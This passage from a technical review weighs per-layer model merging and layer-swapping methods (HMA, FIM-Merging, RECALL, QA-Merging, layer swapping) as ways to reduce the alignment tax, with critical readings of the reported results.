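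The damage can also be very narrow. Yuan's model became much worse at replying with a single label but barely worse at extracting fields from a passage. Ratios tuned on extraction would not have been chosen to protect the labeling task. HMA uses only preference data, so it needs no list of skills, but it also doesn't measure any of the older skills directly.

Lin and colleagues' test shows that tuning on one skill is risky, but it doesn't rule out tuning on a broad set. When Yang and colleagues merged models for six image tasks, average accuracy on two other tasks rose from 61.7 to 70.0 percent. With a different choice of tasks, it rose from 51.1 to 55.5 percent, although accuracy fell slightly on one of the two new tasks. Tuning on several skills can therefore partly protect others, at least among image tasks.

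We also can't tell from this test how much of the problem came from having 26 ratios and how much from using only reading data. HMA did slightly worse with nine blocks than with three, so the number of ratios probably matters. Tuning three ratios on the same reading data would have separated the two causes.

### Breeding and selecting merging recipes

An evolutionary search doesn't need gradients, so it can optimize accuracy directly. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) uses CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws a batch of candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution and scores the model each one produces. It then shifts the distribution toward the best candidates and draws another batch.

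One study merged a Japanese language model with two English math models, all three derived from Mistral-7B. It scored each candidate merge by its accuracy on 1,069 math problems in Japanese. The search tried 1,000 candidates, which required about a million answers. The best candidate solved 52.0 percent of a separate set of 250 problems. The best of the three original models solved 30.0 percent, and the same merging method with standard settings reached 35.2 percent. Fine-tuning one of the originals on the 1,069 problems gave at most 43.2 percent.

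This is good evidence for searching, but not for per-layer ratios. When Akiba and colleagues gave different groups of layers their own settings, they saw no notable improvement, which they attribute to limited data. The merged model they report has only six settings, which are the weight given to each of the three original models' updates and the fraction of each update to keep.

The search also failed to protect a skill it didn't measure. The merged model's average on nine Japanese language tests rose to 70.5, from 66.1 for the Japanese original, but the score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 72.1 to 65.7. None of the three original models was the starting model for another, so the experiment doesn't show whether evolutionary search could reduce the alignment tax. Using it that way would again require a list of skills to score.

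### Measuring how sensitive each layer is

Fisher information can supply ratios without task data. It measures how strongly a small change in a weight affects the probability the model gives to a piece of text. In *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Xia estimated it by running eight sequences of random tokens through the starting model, squaring the gradient for each weight and averaging the results. The method, FIM-Merging, multiplies each layer's Fisher information F_ℓ by the average squared size of its update, ‖δ_ℓ‖², so a layer scores high if its weights are sensitive and training changed them a lot.

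If we leave out a term that cancels, the mixing ratio is

α_ℓ = 1 − σ((s_ℓ − s_max) / (s_max − s_min)), with s_ℓ = log(F_ℓ‖δ_ℓ‖²)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The fraction is 0 for the highest-scoring layer and −1 for the lowest, so the ratios always run from 0.50 to 0.73. A layer halfway between them on the logarithmic scale gets 0.62. The measurements determine how the layers compare with one another, but they have little influence on how far the model as a whole moves back toward its starting weights. In both models that Xia tested, the early layers got the lowest ratios, which agrees with the direction of LiNeS.

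Xia justifies the score with an upper limit on the merging error:

error ≤ ½α(1 − α)‖δ‖² × (largest curvature along the path)

The error here is the distance between the merged model's output and a straight-line blend of the two original models' outputs. But α(1 − α) is largest at α = 0.5, the ratio FIM-Merging gives the highest-scoring layer. Moving that layer's ratio toward 0 or 1 would lower the limit on its error. A large error isn't necessarily harmful either. In Lin, Tan and colleagues' image tests, averaging weights often worked better than blending outputs.

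Xia tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a version of Qwen2.5-Math further trained to write long worked solutions. The goal was to shorten the answers while keeping the accuracy of long reasoning. The further training was supervised learning on worked solutions, not preference training.

The best results came from combining the ratios with TIES, a merging method that discards the less important changes. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, this combination averaged 47.3 percent on six math tests. The strongest competing method averaged 43.3 percent. That method, ACM-TIES, sets its layer ratios by comparing activations. The combination's answers averaged 411 tokens, compared with 5,671 for the long-reasoning model.

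Results for the 7B models help to separate the effect of the ratios from that of the trimming. All scores are percentages.

| Test | One ratio for all layers | Fisher ratios | Fisher ratios with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5 | 89.8 | 92.2 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 84.3 | 90.2 |
| Minerva Math | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.0 | 44.3 | 47.9 |
| CollegeMath | 40.3 | 39.1 | 40.7 |
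| AIME24 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

With Fisher ratios alone, the merged model did worse than with a single ratio on four of the six tests. The largest gain, on AIME24, was only two more correct answers out of 30. The MATH500 score rose by 0.9 points with Fisher ratios alone, but by 6.8 with trimming, which applies Fisher information to individual weights. GSM8K, OlympiadBench and CollegeMath improved only with trimming. Xia compared trimming levels on GSM8K and AIME24, two of the final tests, so those scores may be a little too high.

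The score may suit preference training even less well. Shiromani found that DPO's effect depends almost entirely on the direction of its changes, but the score ignores direction because it multiplies a layer's average sensitivity by the size of its update. The formula also fails for layers that didn't change, like most of those in Yuan's model, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A developer would have to leave those layers out.

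### Comparing the two models' activations

*RECALL* sets ratios according to how similarly two models represent the same text. It mainly combines several specialist models, but the researchers also mixed each specialist with its own starting model, which is closer to the alignment tax setting.

They first pick 20 typical examples from the specialist's training data by clustering, so they need no data from older tasks. They run these examples through both models and average each layer's activations over the tokens. If r_ℓ and r0_ℓ are the results for the specialist and the starting model, the similarity at layer ℓ is

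S_ℓ = average of exp(−‖r_ℓ − r0_ℓ‖² / 2h²)

where h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The specialist's similarity to itself is 1, so its share of the mixture is

α_ℓ = e / (e + e^(S_ℓ))

RECALL's ratio ranges from 0.50 when the activations are identical (S_ℓ = 1) to about 0.73 when they are very different (S_ℓ near 0), the same narrow range as in FIM-Merging. RECALL reports that fine-tuned models stay similar in the lower layers and diverge in the upper ones, so its ratios should also generally rise with depth. Under both methods, the ratios rise much less steeply than in LiNeS with γ = 0.2, where they run from 0.2 to 1.

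The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat separately on sentiment, reading comprehension, translation, exam questions and medical questions. They mixed each fine-tuned model with the starting model and tested the result on all five tasks. The mixtures averaged 45.00 with RECALL and 36.76 with plain averaging, while the fine-tuned models averaged 40.77 before mixing. The next-best method, which randomly drops some of the changes before averaging, reached 42.34.

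Much of RECALL's lead comes from the specialist trained on medical questions. When that specialist was included, the plain average scored 0.11 percent on sentiment classification, while the RECALL mixture scored 70.32 percent. Without it, RECALL's lead over plain averaging shrinks from 8.2 to 5.1 points, and its lead over the best rival shrinks from 2.7 to 1.3 points.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of unequal ratios. Plain averaging presumably gives the specialist a share of 0.5, and RECALL gives it at least that much in every layer, so some of the gain may come from keeping more of the specialist. A fairer test would have compared RECALL with uniform averaging at a specialist share of 0.6 or 0.7.

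As in Xia's experiments, the training in between was supervised. Llama-2-7B-chat had already gone through preference training, so the test shows what can happen when an aligned model learns a new task, but it doesn't cover losses caused by alignment itself. RECALL needs only a few preference prompts and no list of older skills, so it would still be easy to try on a starting model and its aligned version.

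### Tuning only the layers that differ most

In *QA-Merging* (2026), Zhong, Qu and colleagues used activations to decide which layers to tune. They wanted a merged model that reasons at length on hard questions and briefly on easy ones. They compared a long-reasoning model with a short-reasoning one by averaging the cosine distance between their activations,

D_ℓ = 1 − (a_ℓ · b_ℓ) / (‖a_ℓ‖‖b_ℓ‖)

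where a_ℓ and b_ℓ are the two models' activations at layer ℓ. The distance is 0 when the activations point in the same direction. The method tunes the 30 percent of layers with the highest average distance. In the remaining layers, it averages the weights equally and applies a correction to the activations, which it can calculate directly without gradient descent.

The evidence for singling out those layers is fairly weak. In the 1.5B pair, the eight selected layers had an average distance of 0.046, compared with 0.035 for the others. Removing the selection step lowered average accuracy on three tests from 62.7 to 58.7 percent, but most of that drop came from the 30 questions in AIME24. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.1 points.

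To tune the selected layers, Zhong and colleagues had both models answer each of 128 questions 12 times. For each question, they marked as preferred the model that was right more often, or the one that gave shorter answers if the two were equally accurate. They then adjusted the merging coefficients to bring the merged model's activations closer to those of the preferred model and further from those of the other.

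The merged weights in a selected layer are

λ_S ⊙ θ_S + λ_L ⊙ θ_L

where θ_S and θ_L are the weights of the short- and long-reasoning models and ⊙ means that every weight has its own coefficients. For a 1.5B model this gives hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers. The coefficients don't have to add up to 1, so they can move almost any weight to any value. This is much closer to retraining eight layers than to choosing a few mixing ratios.

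QA-Merging still performed well. With the same 1.5B pair that Xia used, it averaged 44.9 percent on seven reasoning tests, compared with 42.5 for plain averaging and 44.3 for the long-reasoning model. It used 2,404 tokens per answer, while the long-reasoning model used 8,162. With two 4B versions of Qwen3, it scored 76.4 percent, compared with 73.5 for plain averaging and 79.3 for the long-reasoning version.

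Tuning so many numbers on only 128 questions could cause overfitting, especially since the questions came from three of the seven test benchmarks. In the 1.5B model, the average gain over plain averaging was 3.2 points on those three benchmarks and 1.8 on the other four. In the 4B model, the gains were 1.2 and 4.0 points, respectively. The improvement therefore isn't limited to the benchmarks used for tuning. But all seven benchmarks test reasoning, so the results don't measure the effect on translation or other unrelated skills.

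Tuning only a few layers could also work for the alignment tax, but the rule for choosing them might not. If preference training changed a layer's activations a lot, that layer could be improving answers, damaging older skills, or both.

### A router that sets the ratios

A network can also learn to set ratios from many earlier examples. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the reverse problem of adding safety to a model after specialist training. Its method, Neural Weight Translation, works on LoRA adapters, small sets of weight changes that turn a general model into, for example, a medical or legal specialist. Two networks rewrite an unsafe adapter. One makes cautious changes that preserve expertise, and the other makes stronger changes to improve safety.

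For each weight matrix, a router looks at simple statistics, such as the mean and variance, and at the position of the layer. It then chooses a number g between 0 and 1 and computes

(1 − g) × cautious version + g × strong version

The router learned from pairs of adapters trained with and without safety data. Across seven models, the method cut the success rate of harmful requests from about 70 to 13 percent, while answers to harmless questions stayed about 88 percent similar to the specialist's. The base models had no safety training, so the method added safety that the adapters lacked rather than restoring anything preference training had taught.

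Arazzi and colleagues compared the weight changes that made adapters safe in different fields and found that these changes pointed in almost unrelated directions. If the changes that damage older skills vary as much between training runs, no fixed set of ratios will suit every run. But training a similar router for the alignment tax would require many aligned models, each paired with a version that had kept its older skills. Arazzi and colleagues could make their safe adapters by adding safety data to the training, whereas no equally simple method exists for preserving every older skill.

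### Could any of these methods reduce the alignment tax?

The methods differ greatly in how much data they need and how many numbers they fit to it. The last column shows whether researchers tested each method on a preference-trained model and its starting model.

| Method | Data for setting the ratios | Numbers fitted | Tested on such a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMA | About 2,000 high-reward answers | 3 by default | Yes |
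| AdaMerging, original | Unlabeled examples from the tasks | One per layer and task | No |
| AdaMerging, Lin and colleagues' version | Labeled reading questions | 26 | Yes |
| Evolutionary merging | 1,069 math problems with answers | 6 | No |
| FIM-Merging | Random tokens | None | No |
| RECALL | 20 examples from the new training data | None | No |
| QA-Merging | 128 questions with answers | Hundreds of millions | No |
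| Neural Weight Translation | Pairs of safe and unsafe adapters | All the weights of its networks | No |

FIM-Merging and RECALL calculate their ratios from a formula, so they can't overfit them in the usual way. But they measure how much a layer changed, or how much the change matters, and not whether it helped or hurt. They even treat large changes in opposite ways. FIM-Merging keeps less of the update in a sensitive layer that moved a lot, while RECALL keeps more of it in a layer whose activations changed a lot. For the alignment tax, the best ratio depends on how the change affects reward and older skills, so a useful measurement would have to capture both.

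We could measure the effect of each layer's update on both preference data and a broad sample of ordinary text. If a layer's update does little for reward but makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, we could move that layer further back toward its weights from before preference training. This would replace a list of tasks with a much broader sample, though it would still miss skills that the text doesn't exercise. Measuring the effect of the actual update, and not just its size, would also account for its direction.

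We should compare any such method with uniform averaging at the same average ratio. This is difficult with FIM-Merging and RECALL because their formulas largely fix the average, but we could shift all the ratios up or down by the same amount, which keeps the differences between layers. If the ratios run from 0.50 to 0.73 and average 0.62, adding 0.18 to each gives an average of 0.80 and a range of 0.68 to 0.91. We could then compare the result with a mixture that uses 0.80 for every layer.

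The important test of a method that uses task data is how well it keeps skills left out of the search. A developer with data for reading, translation, common sense, math and code could tune the ratios on four of them, test the fifth, and repeat this until each skill had been left out once. If the omitted skill regularly did worse than under uniform averaging, the search would be protecting the skills it was tuned on at the expense of the others. Arazzi and colleagues ran a similar check by leaving whole fields, such as chemistry, out of their training data. The success rate of harmful requests in the omitted fields rose by 0.7 to 6.7 points, so most of the protection carried over.

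## What happens when whole layers are swapped instead of averaged?

Swapping is the extreme case of giving each layer its own mixing ratio. Every ratio is either 0 or 1, so each layer comes entirely from one model or the other. In OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 26 layers, a ratio of 0 for layers 1–8 and 1 for layers 9–26 would combine the starting model's first 8 layers with the aligned model's last 18. There are 2²⁶ possible combinations, about 67 million, but researchers usually swap only one or two runs of neighboring layers.

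Swapping whole layers seems riskier than averaging them because it places layers from different models next to each other. These layers were never trained together, so the upper one receives activations that differ from those it received in training.

### Why the layers still fit together

Each transformer layer adds something to the activations it receives:

new h = h + f(h)

where h is the list of numbers entering the layer and f(h) is the layer's own contribution. If a swap further down changes h by a small amount δ, the layer now produces h + δ + f(h + δ). As long as δ is small, f(h + δ) is usually close to f(h), and the rest of the network receives nearly the same input as before.

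Swapping layers changes the model little when two conditions hold. The models must share an origin, so that a given position in the list of numbers means the same thing in both, and training must not have moved them far apart. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, checked the second condition by running the same texts through pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. They used measures including centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two models arrange a set of texts in the same pattern. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer.

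High CKA doesn't guarantee that a swap will work, because CKA ignores rotations. Two models could represent the same texts in the same pattern but rotated, which would make their layers incompatible. Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the average activation moved, which a rotation would normally affect. The shift was small through most of the network but much larger in the last five layers, so joins near the top are the most likely to cause trouble.

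Preference training may leave models even closer together. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that supervised training changed the weights in every layer much more than reinforcement learning did. But Shiromani's DPO results show that a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee a small δ at the join.

### Swapping blocks in OLMo2 and Mistral

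Zhao and colleagues also replaced blocks of layers in pretrained OLMo2 and Mistral models with the matching instruction-tuned blocks, and vice versa. Replacing early or late layers tended to lower scores, while replacing middle layers sometimes raised them slightly.

The differences were tiny. In OLMo2-13B with the pretrained model's output layer, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU by 0.1 percentage points, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.2, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3.

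The analyses described in the paper use samples of 100 and 1,000 questions. A score on 100 questions can't change by 0.001, so the swap test must have used more. On 1,000 questions, a change of 0.003 is three answers. If a swap altered the result on 20 questions, the sampling error in the net change would be about √20/1,000, or 0.0045. Even the gain from the middle layers is within that range. Zhao and colleagues say the same pattern appears across datasets and models, which makes it a little more credible, but these numbers can't establish it.

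The lack of damage is more informative. Replacing a fifth of the layers in a 13-billion-parameter model barely changed its general knowledge, so the layers from the two models evidently worked together. This is an easy test, though, because both models presumably knew most of the same facts.

Training experiments gave somewhat clearer evidence for the middle layers. When Zhao and colleagues trained small LoRA updates in only one of the middle fifths of OLMo2-7B's layers, the model scored 37.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 28 percent when the updates were spread over all the layers. Updates confined to the bottom or top fifth generally did poorly. In Zhu and colleagues' DPO experiments, by contrast, training the bottom layer alone produced most of the gain.

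They also fine-tuned the models on another dataset and measured how much each layer's attention weights changed. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last one. They suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens toward the earlier layers. Preference training may not follow this pattern, since Mukherjee and colleagues found changed weights spread fairly evenly across the layers. If it does, restoring the lower layers would undo relatively little of the update.

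Zhao and colleagues left out preference training to study supervised training on its own. Their survey of public models lists OLMo-2-Instruct as trained only by supervised learning. This appears to be a mistake, because OLMo 2's developers also ran a DPO stage (the one Shiromani repeated for the 1B model). If the swaps used the final Instruct models instead of the earlier supervised versions, the experiments did include some preference training. Even then, each swap combined the Instruct model with the pretrained model, not with the model just before DPO.

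### Language layers around a math model

Swapping can do more when the two models have different strengths. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could solve math problems in languages with almost no math training data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English math problems to make a math expert, and another on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese to make a language expert.

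The idea for the swap came from undoing part of the math training. Bandarkar and colleagues first tried reverting the rows of weights that had changed least, but they had to keep 70 to 80 percent of the parameters updated to preserve the gain in math. Then they restored the pretrained weights in the first five and last two of the 32 layers, and the math expert kept its improvement. This is more surprising for the last two layers, which had changed a lot in training, than for the first five, which had barely changed.

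Since the math expert's changes at the two ends were unnecessary, the researchers replaced those layers with the language expert's. The best settings replaced three to five layers at the bottom and up to two at the top. The table gives average accuracy in percent on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school math problems translated into many languages. The averages cover three experts of each kind and all nine pairings.

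| Language | Pretrained | Language expert | Math expert | Weight averaging | Layer swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

With its default settings, swapping clearly beat averaging at its best settings in Swahili and Telugu, and about matched it in Bengali and Japanese. When both methods used their best settings, swapping led in all four languages, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. But in Japanese, even the best swap scored 40.1 percent on average, less than the math expert alone. Bandarkar and colleagues think their Japanese experts were weak, since the training had hardly improved them on other Japanese tests.

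Swapping Swahili layers into the two ends also lowered the average English math score, from the math expert's 66.2 percent to 64.7. Weight averaging lowered it further, to 62.0. The sampling error for a single model on 250 questions is about three points, and all nine pairings answered the same questions, so small differences in these averages could still be chance.

Bandarkar and colleagues put a buffer of up to two averaged layers at each join so that the output of one expert's layer wouldn't go straight into a layer trained separately. The buffer brought no statistically significant benefit over using the math expert's layers there. They suspect that their experts had changed too little to need it and that longer training or higher learning rates would make a buffer necessary. Averaging did work best for the weights outside the numbered layers, including the matrices that convert tokens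 to activations and activations to next-token scores, so their method swaps layers but averages these other weights.

### Hard joins after much longer training

Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) provide a harder test in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*. They trained six specialists from Qwen3-8B-Base, each to reason at length in a different language, on about 10 billion tokens apiece. Bandarkar and colleagues had used 30,000 to 40,000 examples per expert, or at most about 80 million tokens at the lengths they allowed. Lasbordes and colleagues also used a learning rate at least 250 times higher.

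Models that reason in a language other than English tend to do worse than models that read the question in that language but reason in English. Lasbordes and colleagues trained both kinds on the same questions and found a gap of 1.9 to 3.5 points in the average score across five tests of math, science, general knowledge and code. To narrow the gap, they copied ten middle layers (13 to 22 of 36, counting from 0) from the English specialist into each of the other specialists, without averaging any layers at the joins.

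| Language | Before the swap | After the swap | Reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.36 | 74.74 | 75.04 |
| German | 72.59 | 75.15 | 75.67 |
| Spanish | 72.41 | 74.80 | 74.32 |
| Chinese | 70.80 | 71.62 | 73.89 |
| Swahili | 66.98 | 69.09 | 70.52 |

The swap closed 89 percent of the gap in French, 83 percent in German, 60 percent in Swahili and 27 percent in Chinese. The Spanish model scored slightly higher than its English-reasoning counterpart. Lasbordes and colleagues chose the layers using the French test scores, so the French result may be too high, but the same layers also worked in German, Spanish and Swahili.

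They had picked the middle layers because training had changed those layers in similar ways in every language. The cosine similarity between two languages' updates (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) averaged about 0.6 in this range and was low at both ends of the network. The English layers therefore replaced layers in the native specialist whose updates pointed in roughly the same direction.

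A control experiment separates the effect of joining layers from different models from the effect of the new layers themselves. The French model scored 72.12 with ten layers from the German specialist and 72.34 with ten from the Chinese specialist, almost the same as before the swap. Only the English layers improved its score. So whole layers can be swapped without measurable harm even after long training, at least when the updates agree this well.

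The position of the upper join strongly affected which language the model reasoned in. When the copied layers extended above layer 22, the French model started reasoning in English. In Chinese, even the standard range made about 60 percent of the answers switch to English partway through, so Lasbordes and colleagues stopped at layer 20 instead. In a repeat with the smaller SmolLM3-3B in French, the overall average rose from 53.6 to 55.0, but accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 30.9 to 29.2. Their comparisons don't include averaging the same ten layers, so we can't tell whether that would have worked as well as swapping them, or better.

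### Choosing the layers automatically

In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) used layer swapping to transfer safety training from English to Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they trained a safety expert on 2,000 English examples and a language expert for each of the four languages. They set the boundaries between the experts' layers according to the size of each expert's update, rather than by hand.

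For each layer, they divide the size of an expert's update by the size of the original weights. They then divide that by the expert's total over all layers, which gives the layer's share of the expert's change. The rule compares the shares:

d = safety expert's share − language expert's share

If d is above 0.001, the layer comes from the safety expert, and if d is below −0.001, it comes from the language expert. Otherwise, the layer is an equal average of the two. A typical share in a 32-layer model is about 0.031, so the threshold is low and most clear differences lead to a full swap. A second version chooses separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

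The table gives results in percent for the Llama model, averaged over languages. Two judge models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3Guard, estimated how often answers to harmful requests were unsafe. The other columns show accuracy on tests of knowledge (MMMLU), reading (BELEBELE) and math (MGSM).

| Model | Unsafe, Gemma | Unsafe, Qwen | Knowledge | Reading | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0 | 32.6 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 51.5 |
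| Language experts | 53.9 | 37.8 | 35.3 | 56.3 | 48.8 |
| Safety expert | 24.2 | 16.0 | 34.6 | 54.2 | 48.7 |
| Both updates added (task arithmetic) | 34.9 | 23.0 | 35.7 | 55.7 | 50.0 |
| Hand-set swap | 31.5 | 21.2 | 35.4 | 56.3 | 49.6 |
| Automatic, whole layers | 31.4 | 18.7 | 36.0 | 56.2 | 50.2 |
| Automatic, parts of layers | 31.4 | 19.3 | 36.2 | 55.8 | 50.7 |

(The paper prints 50.1 as the original model's reading average, but the four scores it lists average 55.1.)

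On these averages, both automatic swaps were safer than adding the updates and slightly better at every skill. They were less safe than the safety expert alone and somewhat worse than the original model at knowledge and math. The largest loss was in Korean math, where the original model scored 62.4 percent and both automatic swaps scored 57.6.

The averages also hide large differences between languages. Compared with the hand-set swap, choosing whole layers automatically cut the unsafe rate, as measured by the Gemma judge, from 23.6 to 12.8 percent in Korean but raised it from 40.8 to 48.8 percent in Swahili. The Swahili figures are doubtful, because the two judges put the original model's unsafe rate at 55.9 and 14.7 percent and agreed with human labels on only 64 and 70 percent of the 50 Swahili prompts Shin and Hwang checked. With Qwen3 8B as the base, the automatic swaps were barely safer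 than the original model.

Moving a hand-set boundary by a few layers changed the unsafe rate considerably. With four upper layers taken from the language expert, the unsafe rate in Bengali, as measured by the Qwen judge, was 17.8 percent with six lower layers from that expert, 23.2 percent with eight and 25.7 percent with ten. Shin and Hwang take this as a reason to choose the boundary automatically. But their automatic methods had unsafe rates of 24.8 and 22.3 percent in Bengali. Both were worse than the six-layer version, which averaged only slightly lower on the three skill tests. A developer who can test a few boundaries might do better than the automatic methods.

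The rule wouldn't transfer directly to the alignment tax. If we measure updates from the starting model, that model has no update to compare. If we measure from the pretrained model instead, both updates consist mostly of the same instruction tuning, so their shares would probably be nearly equal in every layer and the rule would average most of the network equally.

The size of a layer's weight change may be the wrong measure for choosing which layers to swap. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, copied runs of layers from reasoning models into instruction-tuned models of the same design. They chose layers whose similarity to the rest of the network had changed most during reasoning training, a measure almost unrelated to how far a layer's weights had moved. Across six sets of models and three math tests, copying these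 layers worked better than copying an equally wide run chosen by weight change in all 18 comparisons.

On average, the copied layers raised math accuracy by 3.2 to 5.1 points, depending on the test. When Lee and colleagues swapped the chosen layers, models still solved 91.9 percent of the problems they had solved before and 18.1 percent of those they had missed. When they swapped the same number of consecutive layers elsewhere in the network, the figures were 82.2 and 10.0 percent. Swapping the wrong layers therefore did considerable damage, even between models with the same origin.

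### Has anyone swapped layers across preference training?

A search of recent preprints found no study that swapped whole layers between a model just before DPO or PPO and the same model afterward and reported scores for the result. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a lower-block mixing ratio of 0 would produce such a swap, but they report no score for that ratio.

Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, swapped individual weight matrices between Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version. Where the two models' activations differed most, they copied the better model's matrices into the weaker one. The best result was 2.33 times the weaker model's score, but the test had only 50 math problems, so this could be a rise from as few as 3 correct answers to 7. They also tried swapping different numbers of matrices and reported the best result, so some of the improvement could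 be luck. Because one model was pretrained and the other had both instruction tuning and preference learning, the swap did not test preference learning alone.

Three of Lee and colleagues' six reasoning models, all from the Ministral family, had also gone through preference training. That stage followed supervised and reinforcement training, so the benefit of the copied layers could come from any of the three.

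In the same study, Lee and colleagues also tested the swap direction that matters for the alignment tax, putting the parent's weights back into a tuned model. When they did this in layers 13–18 of a medical model built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on medical questions went from 72.98 to 73.84 percent, well within the margin of error. Yet copying the medical model's layers 13–18 into the parent raised the parent's score by 6.4 points. Those layers contained useful medical training, but the medical model didn't need it to maintain its accuracy. Similarly, Chaudhury found with activation patching that adding the tuned model's activations had more effect than removing them. The swap result also makes it plausible that an aligned model could lose the update to one block of layers and keep most of its reward.

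### What swapping and averaging can each reach

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports preliminary tests in which averaging a supervised model with its preference-trained version restored skills but lost much of the gain in reward. Whether swapping whole layers could do better depends on how reward and skill change as a layer's mixing ratio rises.

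In an invented example, preference training's changes to the lower, middle and upper blocks add 1, 3 and 4 points of reward and lower the translation score by 4, 3 and 1 points. If both effects are proportional to the mixing ratio, a uniform ratio of 0.5 adds 4 points of reward and reduces translation by 4 points. Restoring the lower block to its original weights and keeping the other two as trained also reduces translation by 4 points, but adds 7 points of reward. When effects add up like this, the best mixture keeps the trained blocks that give the most reward per point of lost skill, and at most one block needs a ratio between 0 and 1, so swapping whole blocks is nearly ideal.

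Suppose instead that half of each block's change brings three quarters of its gain in reward and only a quarter of its drop in translation. A uniform ratio of 0.5 then raises reward by 6 points and lowers translation by 2. Swapping whole blocks among these three raises reward by at most 4 points for the same drop in translation. This assumption may be more accurate for small updates. Moser and colleagues argue that the loss on an old task rises with the square of the change, so half the change does a quarter of the damage. Reward would level off along a similar curve if training stopped near the reward's peak.

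Swapping has an advantage when layers change together. Suppose one layer produces a new signal, the next layer uses it, and the strength of the resulting behavior is the product of the two changes. Averaging both layers at a ratio of 0.5 leaves only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the behavior. A swap that takes both layers from the aligned model keeps all of it, while a swap that takes only one of them removes it completely. This could be one reason moving a boundary by two layers had such a large effect in Bengali.

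A swap also can't separate a benefit from a drawback when both come from the same layer. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tests a layer like the one Zhu and colleagues added to Qwen2.5-7B. Raising the layer's effect to a setting of 2 lowered the math score from 82.22 to 65.50 percent but raised the score on a test of truthfulness from 56.37 to 61.05. Removing the layer restores the math score but loses the gain in truthfulness, so only an intermediate setting offers a compromise.

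Swapping whole layers seems most likely to fail when the join between the two models' layers is near the output. When Lee and colleagues put a reasoning model's last eight layers into the medical model, accuracy on medical questions dropped sharply and the text often became repetitive. The French and Chinese models that slipped into English also had joins too high in the network. Restoring the starting model's lower block would avoid a join near the output, though the join just above that block could still fail. Multiple-choice scores might not reveal such a failure, so reading some of the model's full answers would be important.

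If a join causes trouble, averaging a layer or two on each side is the repair that takes the least compute, though nobody has yet shown a case where it was needed. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) describes training the transplanted layers together with one neighboring layer on each side, which takes more compute. It also gives up the main convenience of swapping, which is that no training is needed, and it could damage older skills again.
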